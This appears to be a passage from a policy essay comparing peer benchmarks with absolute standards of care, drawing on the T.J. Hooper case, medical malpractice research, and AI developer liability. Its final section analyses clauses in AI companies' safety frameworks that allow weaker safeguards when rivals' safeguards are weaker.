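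The survey's funding is another reason for caution. ThoughtLab thanks its sponsors for funding the research, and a finding that companies should spend more on security would benefit any sponsor that sells security products or advice. The result may still be true, but it would be unwise to base a budget on it. BCG, which advises companies on security, warns that "security spending is not a good proxy for security effectiveness."

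### Checklists and ratings

A company can instead measure itself against a list of controls, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The list doesn't depend on how other companies perform, so a whole industry can fail it. It also shows specific gaps, such as a missing plan for recovering from an attack, which a spending ratio doesn't. But *A Large-Scale Firm Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset* (2024) notes that frameworks help firms decide what to buy but not how much to spend.

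Checklists also measure whether a company has a process, which is easier to establish than whether the process works. At least one security chief told Moore and colleagues that his main goal was to comply with the framework and keep audit findings low. The researchers were struck by how confident security chiefs were in their frameworks even as major breaches kept happening. They suspect that firms trust measures of process too much and give too little attention to results.

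The breach figures give some support to that suspicion. Organisations that rated themselves as advanced on the NIST framework averaged 0.76 material breaches in the year, only about 6% fewer than the 0.81 average for the others. The top rating for each activity in ThoughtLab's survey also included the statement "We are ahead of most of our peers", so a company could score itself highly partly because its competitors were bad.

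Security ratings are meant to measure results more directly than spending does. Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan an organisation's internet-facing systems for problems such as infected computers and unpatched software, and turn the findings into a score. The organisation doesn't have to cooperate, and it can't raise its score just by spending more. The spam rankings in Whinston's experiments worked the same way. But an outside scan misses most of what happens inside a network, so a company can secure its public systems and still have no defence against an employee who steals data.

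A rating can serve as an absolute standard or as a peer benchmark, depending on how people use it. A customer that refuses to buy from any supplier below a fixed score has set a crude absolute standard. A board that asks only whether its company's score is above the industry average is again comparing the company with its peers, although a rating is a closer measure of security than a budget.

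## The T.J. Hooper: when common practice is not reasonable care

A company sued over an accident will often defend itself by showing that it did what the rest of its trade does. Negligence law requires reasonable care, so a court has to decide how far common practice determines what is reasonable. If common practice always determined what was reasonable, a careless trade would set itself a low legal standard. An American appeals court rejected that rule in 1932, in a case about two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*.

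### Two barges lost off New Jersey

In March 1928 the tugs were taking coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, each towing three barges in a line. According to the court's opinion (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*), they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on 8 March. The weather was fair then, but the wind rose the next morning and became a gale before noon. The last barge in each tow leaked badly and eventually sank, though both crews got off safely.

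The weather bureau broadcast forecasts from Arlington at ten every morning and ten every evening. On the 8th, the morning forecast predicted that winds would increase the next day, Friday. One northbound captain learned the substance of it around noon, saw that his barometer had fallen a little, and put in at the Breakwater that afternoon. Three other tows followed him. The evening forecast was worse, predicting "fresh to strong" winds.

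The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received neither forecast because the radios on board didn't work. The sets, "partly a toy", belonged to the captains, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them. The captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard something like the evening forecast. The captain of the *Hooper* said the same, but the lawyer questioning him had exaggerated the forecast by calling it a "storm warning".

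Judge Learned Hand accepted that tug owners did not generally supply radios; only one line did. He held the tugs liable anyway, because a suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable, and because a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges has few other ways to avoid a storm. He wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He concluded that courts must decide what the law requires, and that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

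The barges' pumps had failed, and Hand thought sound barges would probably have survived the gale. The barges therefore shared liability with the tugs for the lost coal, and each tug was liable for only half the value of its barge.

Hand said there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so the facts were milder than the line about universal disregard that lawyers remember. Where some owners had thought a device necessary, he was willing to say that they were right "and the others too slack". He also relied heavily on the four tows that took shelter, and remarked that courts seldom have such good evidence from impartial experts. Peer comparison therefore mattered a great deal in *The T.J. Hooper*, but Hand compared the tugs with their most careful peers instead of the typical ones.

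In a history of the case, the law professor Richard Epstein doubts that radios were as rare as the opinion suggests (Epstein (1992), *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*). The opinion gives some reason for doubt. Hand counted the radios that owners supplied, but captains also brought their own, and at least three of the four captains who sheltered had received the forecast or something like it. If most tugs did carry a working radio, the two tugs in this case fell below the custom of their trade, and the case is a weaker example of a court overruling an industry. Later courts still adopted the principle.

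### Evidence, but not the answer

The usual rule in the United States is that customary practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. *Trimarco v. Klein*, a New York case from 1982, involved a landlord who had fallen behind customary practice. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was getting out of the bath in his rented apartment when the shower door, which was ordinary glass, shattered and cut him badly. Landlords in the area had been using safety glass or plastic for new and replacement shower doors since at least 1965, and the jury found for Trimarco.

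New York's highest court agreed that the custom was enough to support a verdict against the landlord, but it ordered a new trial because the jury had also heard about a statute that didn't apply to old doors. The judges took custom seriously because it reflects the experience of many people, proves that a precaution is practical, and gives everyone in the trade a chance to learn the safer way. But they added that customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else", so a jury must still ask whether the custom is reasonable.

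*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported cases to see whether courts treat technical standards the same way. It finds that complying with a standard almost never wins a case by itself, and that failing to comply is rarely enough to lose one. The sample was fairly small, and Hurwitz and Lu researched and drafted the article with ChatGPT, which may explain why one footnote attributes to Hand a phrase about "collective and cumulative learning" that isn't in his opinion. But the main finding fits *Trimarco* and *The T.J. Hooper* well and is probably sound.

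### Hand's formula

If custom doesn't define reasonable care, something else has to. Hand proposed an answer in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. He compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. A defendant who skips the precaution is negligent if

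*B* < *P* × *L*

Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so in practice *P* is the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability. Suppose a barge and its cargo are worth $100,000, and a radio would cut the yearly chance of losing them from 1% to 0.5%. The radio prevents an expected loss of $500 a year. The tug's owner is negligent to sail without it if it costs $100 a year to buy and maintain, but not if it costs $1,000 a year, regardless of how many other tugs have one.

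Hand's formula makes nearly the same comparison as the Gordon-Loeb model, except that it counts everyone's losses. If the low-risk firm from the earlier example spent $330,000 to match its peers, its next dollar would still prevent about $2.43 of loss, including its customers' losses, so the firm would be negligent by Hand's test.

The formula is not quite an absolute standard like the aviation figure, because it allows any risk that would cost more to remove than it's worth. A very dangerous activity could pass Hand's test if safety were expensive enough. But the level of care the formula requires doesn't fall just because other firms are careless.

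### Why juries come back to common practice

Custom is much easier to prove than the numbers in Hand's formula. Trimarco's lawyer established part of the custom by getting the landlord's own managing agent to agree that it existed. To use the formula properly, a lawyer has to find an expert who can estimate the probability of a rare accident, then defend that estimate against a different one from the other side's expert.

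A plaintiff who proves that other firms take a precaution also rebuts the objection that it can't be done. Without such proof, a plaintiff can struggle even to reach a jury. Hurwitz and Lu cite a California case in which the plaintiff lost without a trial because his expert offered only a personal opinion that higher standards were warranted. They also found that when courts give a lot of weight to a manufacturer's compliance with a standard, it's often because the plaintiff can't point to a concrete alternative.

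This gives firms below the customary level a strong incentive to improve and everyone else a weak one. If something goes wrong at a firm below that level, the plaintiff can show the jury that competitors did better. A firm at the customary level is fairly safe from liability unless the plaintiff can prove that the whole industry was lagging. The effect is roughly that of the raise-only rule with the target in the middle. Hand's holding makes it possible to raise the middle too, but someone has to bring that case and win it, and winning is much easier if at least one firm has already adopted the precaution.

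### The cost of being first

A firm that replaces common practice with something better may take on more legal risk than firms that keep to it. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that by measuring care against custom, courts tax innovators and subsidise firms that replicate conventional technology. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, explains how this happens in medical malpractice, which the paper also covers. Doctors who innovate necessarily depart from custom, so their conduct looks unreasonable if their patients are harmed.

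Suppose the usual method causes ten accidents a year and a new one causes five, each doing $1 million of harm. If a firm using the usual method can cite custom in its defense and wins nine of its ten cases, it pays $1 million. If a firm using the new method cannot cite custom and loses four of its five cases, it pays $4 million, four times as much, even though it caused half the harm.

The argument is strongest when a new method replaces the customary one. A tug owner who adds a radio still has a barometer and an experienced captain, so a jury would probably not blame him for adding it. An AI developer that keeps its rivals' safeguards and adds another is in a similar position. A developer that drops a standard misuse filter because it has invented something better takes the kind of risk that Parchomovsky and Stein describe, although the *Hooper* rule lets it argue to the jury that the new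 method was reasonable.

### Custom as a ratchet

Custom can also change without any new invention. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, describes a shopkeeper who worries about customers slipping. Nobody can say exactly how much care is reasonable, so he installs extra handrails and thicker carpets to be safe. If other shopkeepers do the same, these precautions become ordinary and courts start to expect them. A cautious shopkeeper must then do even more to avoid liability, and the cycle repeats.

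This is the same arithmetic as in chief executives' pay. Gibson doesn't claim that it explains everything, because then "we would all be wearing bubble wrap and driving two miles per hour." It occurs only where the law refers to what people actually do and people consistently do more than the law requires. Courts can interrupt it by applying a test that isn't based on practice, such as Hand's formula. Gibson's detailed evidence comes from medicine, where courts defer to custom far more than they did with tugs.

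Gibson also points out that the ratchet can loosen the standard of care. He imagines a speed limit that is continually reset to the average speed of recent traffic. If fines are rare and drivers are in a hurry, they will exceed the limit a little, the limit will rise, and they will exceed it again. Drawing on earlier work by John Calfee and Richard Craswell, he expects people to take too little care when cutting corners pays well and they will probably escape liability. He expects them to take too much when extra care is cheap and even careful people sometimes lose in court.

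AI developers probably face both situations. Warnings, documentation and pop-up messages about mental health cost little, and a developer worried about lawsuits from users might well add more of them every year. Strong protection for a model's weights is expensive and could delay a release, while the chance of paying damages for a theft that leads to disaster years later seems small. Custom could therefore grow stricter over time for the cheap precautions and laxer for some of the most important ones.

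### The case for trusting custom

Epstein has defended custom as a legal standard. In Gibson's summary, he argues that people who deal with each other repeatedly and voluntarily have good reason to find arrangements that suit both sides, so the customs that survive tend to be efficient. A judge who sees the trade for a few days has, in Epstein's words, "inferior knowledge and a weaker incentive to get things right." Years later, in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, he still defended custom "in a wide range" of contexts.

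The argument has some force for the tugs. The barge owner had a towing contract and could have insisted on a working radio, or paid less for a tow without one. A judge who requires radios after a storm may also underestimate the cost of carrying them on all the voyages when nothing happened.

But Epstein's reasoning depends on the victims having a say. A business customer can bargain with the developer over a model's reliability, but someone killed in an attack planned with the model's help never dealt with the developer. Customs between developers and their customers have no built-in tendency to protect that person. Custom also becomes tested knowledge only through time and feedback, such as shopkeepers get from seeing many people slip. AI developers have seen few catastrophes, so their habits for preventing them have had very little testing.

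### Suing an AI developer for carelessness

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) points out that negligence law already applies to AI developers without any new statute. Choi would ask whether the people who designed, tested and maintained a system were careful enough. By his description, a reasonable developer would know the commonly used techniques, but courts wouldn't expect it to use research that is not yet well established in practice. Choi repeats Hand's warning that an entire industry can lag, but the level of care he describes is still fairly close to what most developers do.

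He goes further and suggests that customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better than reasonable care. Because practices are changing quickly and experts disagree about them, he would allow different approaches and hold developers liable only for departing from every accepted one. Experts would have to describe the industry's customs in court, which would make those customs more public. Courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices.

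Those are real advantages, but the proposal would take away courts' power to find a whole industry careless, which people worried about severe AI risks might want courts to keep. Choi himself notes that AI developers are relatively few and use fairly similar methods. Such a group can easily overlook the same risk. Hurwitz and Lu add that courts mostly reserve the professional standard for occupations that license and discipline their own members, which computer science doesn't do.

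But Hand's formula would be hard to apply to frontier models. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and the catastrophe it guards against would do $1 trillion of damage. The safeguard is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 20,000. Nobody can currently tell a jury confidently whether a particular safeguard does that. The jury may instead ask what other developers do, because that is one of the few questions a witness can answer.

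A negligence case also requires an injury. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but has no victim to compensate. A developer could run a serious risk for years without being sued. The tug owner did not learn what reasonable care required until four years after the barges sank. A catastrophe could also do far more damage than any developer could pay for.

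### Safety frameworks as evidence

Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter court mainly as evidence. Experts could use documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, to explain what competent development looks like. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will excuse a developer merely for complying, because AI standards are arriving unusually early, before engineers have much experience of accidents. Formal standards for older technologies such as cars mostly came after decades of use.

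A developer's own safety framework resembles an internal policy, which courts treat as relevant but not decisive. A developer that followed a sensible framework has good evidence of care, but one that ignored its framework has given the plaintiff a written account of what it thought was necessary. Having a framework probably doesn't create a new legal duty, since courts usually also want proof that someone relied on the promise or that it increased the risk.

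Legislatures can give standards more force. Some US states already presume that a product is not defective if it met certain standards, and in a few narrow areas compliance effectively ends the case. If a state did this for AI, and the industry had written the standards, plaintiffs would find it very hard to argue that the whole industry was lagging.

Early lawsuits have not resolved how much weight common practice deserves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death case about a minor's relationship with an AI companion, a federal court let the main claims proceed in May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as categorically protected speech. The parties had settled by January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so the case produced no ruling on what reasonable care requires of a chatbot developer. Hurwitz and Lu suspect that early settlements will keep delaying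 such rulings, though the settlements may still lead companies to change their practices.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Tesla's driver-assistance software, the judge allowed the company to cite an industry classification under which its system required constant driver supervision. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million in August 2025. The classification defines levels of automation without specifying how safe a car must be, so the verdict is only weak evidence of how a jury would treat a real safety standard.

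### The duty in SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The term meant harm on the scale of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

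The bill would also have required courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care to compare its safety protocol with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and to consider the protocol's quality and how faithfully the developer had followed it. These considerations were relevant but not conclusive, which is essentially the *Hooper* rule. A developer with a typical protocol could have cited its peers in its defence and still lost. SB 53, which California enacted the following year, relies mainly on disclosure and contains no such duty of care.

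### Weakening a safeguard because a rival did

Williams and colleagues argue that a developer that uses a competitor clause to relax its safeguards could weaken its legal defense, even if it is following a rival's example. A defendant in a negligence case can often argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but a developer that identified a risk, built a safeguard against it and later weakened the safeguard has already shown that it foresaw the risk.

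The developer's better defence is probably causation. Normally a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and the developer can reply that the attacker would have used the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues answer by comparing this to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even if that mine had protected him, because the other four did not. Some courts would hold every owner liable anyway, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for his death.

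The analogy is imperfect because the worker was exposed at all five mines, whereas an attacker may have used only one model. If that model's developer had weakened its safeguards, the claim that the attacker could easily have switched to another model is speculation, and a jury might not believe it. Williams and colleagues say they haven't done a full legal analysis, and the answer would vary from state to state.

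If this argument is right, a developer that described the risk clearly and promised a specific safeguard is more exposed to liability than a rival that wrote nothing down. Fear of liability might therefore discourage a developer from lowering its safeguards, but it might also encourage its lawyers to make the next version of the framework vaguer.

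## Doctors judged by customary practice

Medicine is the main exception to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. In malpractice cases, American courts have traditionally treated customary practice as the definition of reasonable care. A doctor who does what other competent doctors do has met the legal standard, even if the patient is badly harmed. Choi proposes holding AI developers to much the same standard of customary care.

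Malpractice law is therefore a peer benchmark that courts enforce. Many states have changed which doctors count as peers, and they did so at different times, which lets researchers see how doctors responded.

### The rule and the reasons for it

Peizer (1975) explains in *Physicians and Surgeons* that a patient suing for malpractice normally had to prove what the profession's practice was, that the doctor departed from it, and that the departure caused the injury. In a Washington State case, a patient had serious complications after a surgeon removed his gall bladder. The court held that the surgeon wasn't negligent because he had used a recognised method.

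Judges deferred to doctors because they doubted that jurors could evaluate medical technique. They also worried that jurors who saw a badly injured patient would assume someone had been careless, and that doctors who feared this would stop trusting their own judgement. Few jurors could evaluate the security of an AI model either, so the argument applies fairly well to AI.

A jury could still find an accepted practice negligent if medical experts testified that the practice itself was bad, or if the mistake was obvious to anyone. Surgeons who left a sponge inside a patient could lose even if they showed that it was customary to rely on nurses to count the sponges.

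### A glaucoma test for patients under 40

Barbara Helling first saw two ophthalmologists in 1959 because she was short-sighted. From 1963 she went back many times with trouble that they thought came from her contact lenses. In October 1968 one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which that pressure slowly damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. The doctor testified that she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

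Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. Only about one in 25,000 people that young had it, compared with 2 to 3% of older people. The jury found for the doctors, but Washington's Supreme Court reversed. Justice Hunter's opinion in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) quotes Hand's warning that a whole profession may lag, and describes the pressure test as simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive. The court held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving a new jury to decide only the damages.

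Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call the doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He preferred to say that the court was imposing something close to strict liability, which makes defendants pay even when they are not at fault.

The court also didn't do the calculation that Hand's formula calls for. Suppose the test cost $10. Testing 25,000 younger patients once would cost $250,000 and find about one case, while finding a case among patients over 40 would cost about $500. Saving a young woman's sight may well be worth $250,000, but repeat tests and false alarms would add to the cost. The profession's cut-off at 40 was at least defensible, and a court that overrules custom can also be wrong.

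The next year, Washington's legislature passed a statute meant to nullify the decision and restore the custom rule. It required patients to prove that a doctor had failed to exercise the "skill, care and learning possessed by other persons in the same profession". Doctors don't always use all the skill they possess, so this wording could be read to require more than customary care. In 1983 the state's Supreme Court read the statute as requiring the care of a reasonably prudent practitioner. Justice Andersen explained in *Watson v. Hockett* (1986) that what doctors actually do was still relevant evidence, but not necessarily conclusive. The resulting rule was very like the *Hooper* rule.

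### From local custom to national custom

Courts that defer to customary practice still have to decide which doctors' practice to use as the standard. Under the old locality rule, they compared doctors with others in the same area, which protected rural doctors from being held to the higher standards of big cities.

From the 1960s onward, most states replaced the locality rule with a national standard. Courts still judged doctors against their peers, but those peers now included doctors across the whole country. This was a large change, because doctors in different regions treat similar patients very differently.

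The law professor Michael Frakes used these changes as a natural experiment in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013). He used records from a national survey of hospital discharges to measure how often doctors in each state performed various obstetric and cardiac treatments and diagnostic procedures. He then compared states that switched to a national standard with states that didn't switch at that time. If a state's rate moved closer to the national rate after the switch, and rates in the comparison states did not, the new standard was probably responsible.

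The gap between state and national rates shrank by 30 to 50%. Suppose doctors nationally perform a procedure on 20% of eligible patients, while one state's rate is 26% and another's is 14%. Closing 40% of the gap would bring the first state down to 23.6% and the second up to 16.4%.

Frakes's figure covers states that began above the national rate and states that began below it. Both groups probably moved toward that rate, because if they started equally far from it and only one moved, that group would have had to close 60 to 100% of its gap. He found no associated change in patients' health.

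A later study of surgery, Frakes and colleagues' *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), also found that local rates converged on the national rate, particularly in rural counties. Rural doctors may have converged more because they had been the furthest from national practice or had relied most on the locality rule.

### What happened to the quality of care

Doctors in a state can perform an average number of operations and still perform them badly. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, examined the same kind of legal change but measured the quality of care. They found evidence that care improved where the new standard was higher than the old one, and no evidence that it worsened where the new standard was lower.

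The details are in two earlier drafts. Frakes and Jena (2014) report that 13 states and the District of Columbia adopted national standards between 1979 and 2005, while Maryland moved away from one. The researchers used four main measures from the hospital survey, which collects about 260,000 records a year: deaths in hospital from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, admissions that good outpatient care should have prevented, injuries to mothers during childbirth, and preventable complications of delivery. For each measure, they sorted states by whether care started out better or worse than the national average.

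The table gives the basic estimates from Frakes and Jena (2015), converted from logarithms into ordinary percentages. A minus sign means that care improved.

| Measure | States that began with worse care | States that began with better care |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | −7% | +5% |
| Avoidable admissions | −42% | −1% |
| Childbirth injuries | −33% | +5% |
| Preventable delivery complications | −33% | +12% |

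The states with worse care improved on every measure. Frakes and Jena estimate that the change closed roughly half of the gap in childbirth injuries. These states had not been catching up before they switched, which makes it less likely that they were just recovering from a few unusually bad years. When Frakes and Jena adjusted for other differences and each state's own trend, the improvements in avoidable admissions and delivery complications remained large and statistically significant. The estimates still showed declines in deaths and childbirth injuries, but these were no longer significant.

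The evidence that care did not get worse in the better states is weaker. Three of the four estimates point toward worse care, though they are mostly small and generally not statistically significant. The rise in deaths also seems to have begun before the law changed, so the new standard may not have caused it. But the estimates are imprecise. For delivery complications, a rough calculation from the reported standard errors, treating the two groups of states as independent, gives a range from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 37%. A decline in care as large as the improvement elsewhere is harder to rule out for complications than for avoidable admissions.

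*Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access to Physician Services* found a similar asymmetry in the supply of surgeons. After the switch, surgeons became a larger share of doctors in regions that had started with relatively few, but their share didn't fall in regions that had started with many.

### Convergence in quantity and in quality

The results suggest that the same legal change moved the quantity of treatment toward the middle from both above and below, but raised the quality of care mainly where it had been low. The effect on quality resembles that of the raise-only rule in the example of the five firms. It differs from the effect in San Marcos, where households that had been using less electricity than average began to use more.

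The difference may come from what doctors can be sued for. A doctor who operates unusually often might face a claim for unnecessary surgery, and one who rarely operates might face a claim for withholding it, so moving toward the average is safer for both. Doctors aren't sued for having unusually few childbirth injuries among their patients, so a lower standard allows worse care without requiring it.

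Frakes and Jena suspect that doctors responded to information as well as to fear of liability. A national standard may have taught doctors in weaker regions about better methods, while doctors who already used those methods had no reason to forget them. This could also explain why good care might survive a looser standard, because doctors who abandoned it would be knowingly choosing treatment they believed was worse for their patients.

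Someone evaluating AI developers could easily confuse the two kinds of convergence. If every developer started running about the same number of dangerous-capability tests, their practices would look more alike, but the tests might be no better at finding danger. A count of tests would show the same drop whether a developer cut useless tests, which would not reduce safety, or good ones, which would make its models more dangerous.

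Care that catches up with the national average can still be inadequate. In the cancer screening surveys included in Frakes and Jena's data, only 40% of people aged 50 to 75 had had a recommended type of bowel examination in the previous five years, so a doctor could match that figure and still leave most eligible patients without that examination.

### Why heavier penalties change little

Frakes and Jena also studied laws that cap the damages a patient can win for pain and suffering. They compare a change in the standard of care to a change in the speed limit, and a cap on damages to a change in the fine for speeding. If the threat of large awards were keeping care well above what doctors would otherwise provide, quality should have fallen in states that adopted caps, but it barely changed. In the basic estimates, deaths in hospital rose by 0.8%, and the data were inconsistent with a rise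 of more than about 7%.

They argue that a penalty for falling below custom gives doctors little reason to exceed it. Suppose a precaution costs a doctor $100, and its benefit ranges evenly from nothing for the healthiest patients to $500 for the sickest. The precaution is worth taking for the sickest 80%. But if doctors think the benefit is half what it really is, they will take the precaution only for the sickest 60%, and that becomes the custom.

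A court that enforces this custom will not hold a doctor liable for neglecting the 20% of patients in between. Doubling the damages makes no difference, because doctors who follow custom don't pay any. If the court instead required the precaution for the sickest 80%, a doctor who skipped it for one of the neglected patients would owe between $100 and $200, which is at least as much as the precaution costs.

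Doctors can't always predict how a court will describe custom, so some will do a little extra to be safe, as Gibson's shopkeeper did. Heavier penalties could strengthen that effect, but it seems small. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) discusses a review of 37 studies, which concluded that greater exposure to liability was not associated with better care.

The evidence from caps is limited because a cap may not change the pressure on doctors very much. Most doctors have insurance that pays the damages, and studies disagree about how much caps reduce the number of lawsuits. Still, the results for caps are consistent with those for national standards. When practice is inadequate, changing the benchmark seems to do more than increasing the penalty for missing the old one.

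### How far this applies to AI developers

Doctors who fall below the standard risk a lawsuit from an injured patient, which brings stress and damages their reputation. A developer that voluntarily compares itself with its rivals faces no such penalty for doing badly. If Frakes and Jena are right about information, penalties may matter less than they seem, and showing weaker developers what better ones do could be enough to improve them. But privately informing companies how much spam they sent, and how they ranked, did not reduce it, so information alone may not achieve much when the benefits of improvement go mainly to outsiders.

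Doctors can also find out what other doctors do. They train together, read the same journals and move between hospitals, and expert witnesses can describe the profession's habits in court. An AI developer mainly sees what its rivals publish, so it could easily mistake the average policy document for the average level of protection.

Researchers could tell that care had improved because hospitals treat many people. About 4% of the deliveries in Frakes and Jena's sample involved a serious injury to the mother and 16% involved a preventable complication, so a change of a third shows up clearly in the records. Nobody can measure a similar change in the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting catastrophes.

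Any one state also had little effect on the national average, so when doctors in Wyoming changed their practice to match the rest of the country, their target hardly moved. But in an industry of five developers, each score has a fifth of the weight in the mean. If the firm with a safety score of 80 dropped to 30, the mean would fall from 36 to 26, and the other four would have a lower target.

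## Clauses that let AI developers lower safeguards when a rival's are weaker

Under the safety frameworks of some AI developers, a single careless rival can be enough to justify weaker safeguards. Courts, by contrast, judge doctors by the custom of their profession, which one careless doctor doesn't change.

Williams and colleagues analysed these clauses in a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. Of the 13 organisations that had a safety framework by October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how a model's risk compares with that of competitors' models. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

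### One model, several baselines

How much marginal risk a model adds depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack would be 0.1% without generative AI, competitors' models have raised it to 1%, and a firm's new model would raise it to 1.1%. That absolute risk of 1.1% is a full percentage point higher than it would be without generative AI, but only a tenth of a point higher than with the competitors' models alone.

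The smaller figure is right for a firm that wants to know what its own decision changes, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the world has become.

Other industries rarely use competitors as the baseline. The closest parallel Williams and colleagues found is in biosecurity. If many laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk, whereas work with a new pathogen adds a lot. But biosecurity research, unlike frontier AI, operates under strict official oversight.

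### What the companies wrote

OpenAI's ordinary rule is close to an absolute standard, though it sets no numerical threshold. *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) defines a model's capability as "High" if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI can deploy a High model only once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The three areas tracked are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

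A section headed "Marginal risk" makes an exception. If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area. It has to meet these conditions:

- It must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has really done this.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
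- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases a system with weaker safeguards, but the framework itself also covers a rival that has developed one without releasing it. Attackers can't use an unreleased model unless somebody steals it, so it's hard to see why its existence should justify weaker misuse filters.

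OpenAI also takes competitors into account in ordinary decisions about whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on a review of rivals' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't apply the conditions in its marginal-risk section to this step, so a rival's poor safeguards could make OpenAI's look sufficient without OpenAI announcing anything.

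Critics reacted to the clause within a day. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who thought the clause signaled a coming race to the bottom. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that the race was "speeding up". They were responding to OpenAI's one-sentence summary, quoted in the article, that it "may adjust our requirements". The clause's conditions make the exception much narrower than this summary suggests.

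The clause still seems to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It still uses that framework alongside its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal requirements. In *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time and identified the framework it had applied by linking to the April 2025 announcement.

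Anthropic's exception began as an emergency measure. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it adopted a much broader clause, which it kept in its May 2025 revision. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world.

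Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that its own models would add little risk. It promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to stay safer than the rival. In 2026, Anthropic replaced the clause with commitments that refer to competitors differently.

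Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had no such clause. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still allowed lower security for a model if public models with weaker security were at least as capable.

The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the sentence about lower security. When Google assesses safeguards against misuse, it may also consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. Its list of considerations for misalignment, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, doesn't include this comparison.

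Google's rule on security covers both kinds of risk. The company may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if, for instance, that level matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. The rule doesn't specify whether "others" means the weakest developer, the typical one or the best, and it includes none of OpenAI's conditions. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's staff welcomes the higher security level that Google now recommends for misuse risks, but notes that Google doesn't specify when or how it would involve outside experts. Outside experts may therefore never see Google's judgement that other models are no better protected.

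Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. A competitor's model might therefore keep one of Meta's below the threshold. Suppose two developers release equally capable models, either of which could help someone build a weapon. On a literal reading, neither model is critical, even though the weapon has become easier to build. Meta wouldn't have to lower any safeguards, because the strictest ones would never apply. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta uses the test in practice. Google, by contrast, defines its misuse thresholds against a baseline without generative AI, so a competitor's model can't stop one of Google's from reaching them.

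Microsoft's and Amazon's clauses were vaguer. In the versions that Williams and colleagues examined in October 2025, Microsoft considered how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weights models, which anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools. Its only example of a tool was internet search, so Amazon may not have had competitors' models in mind.

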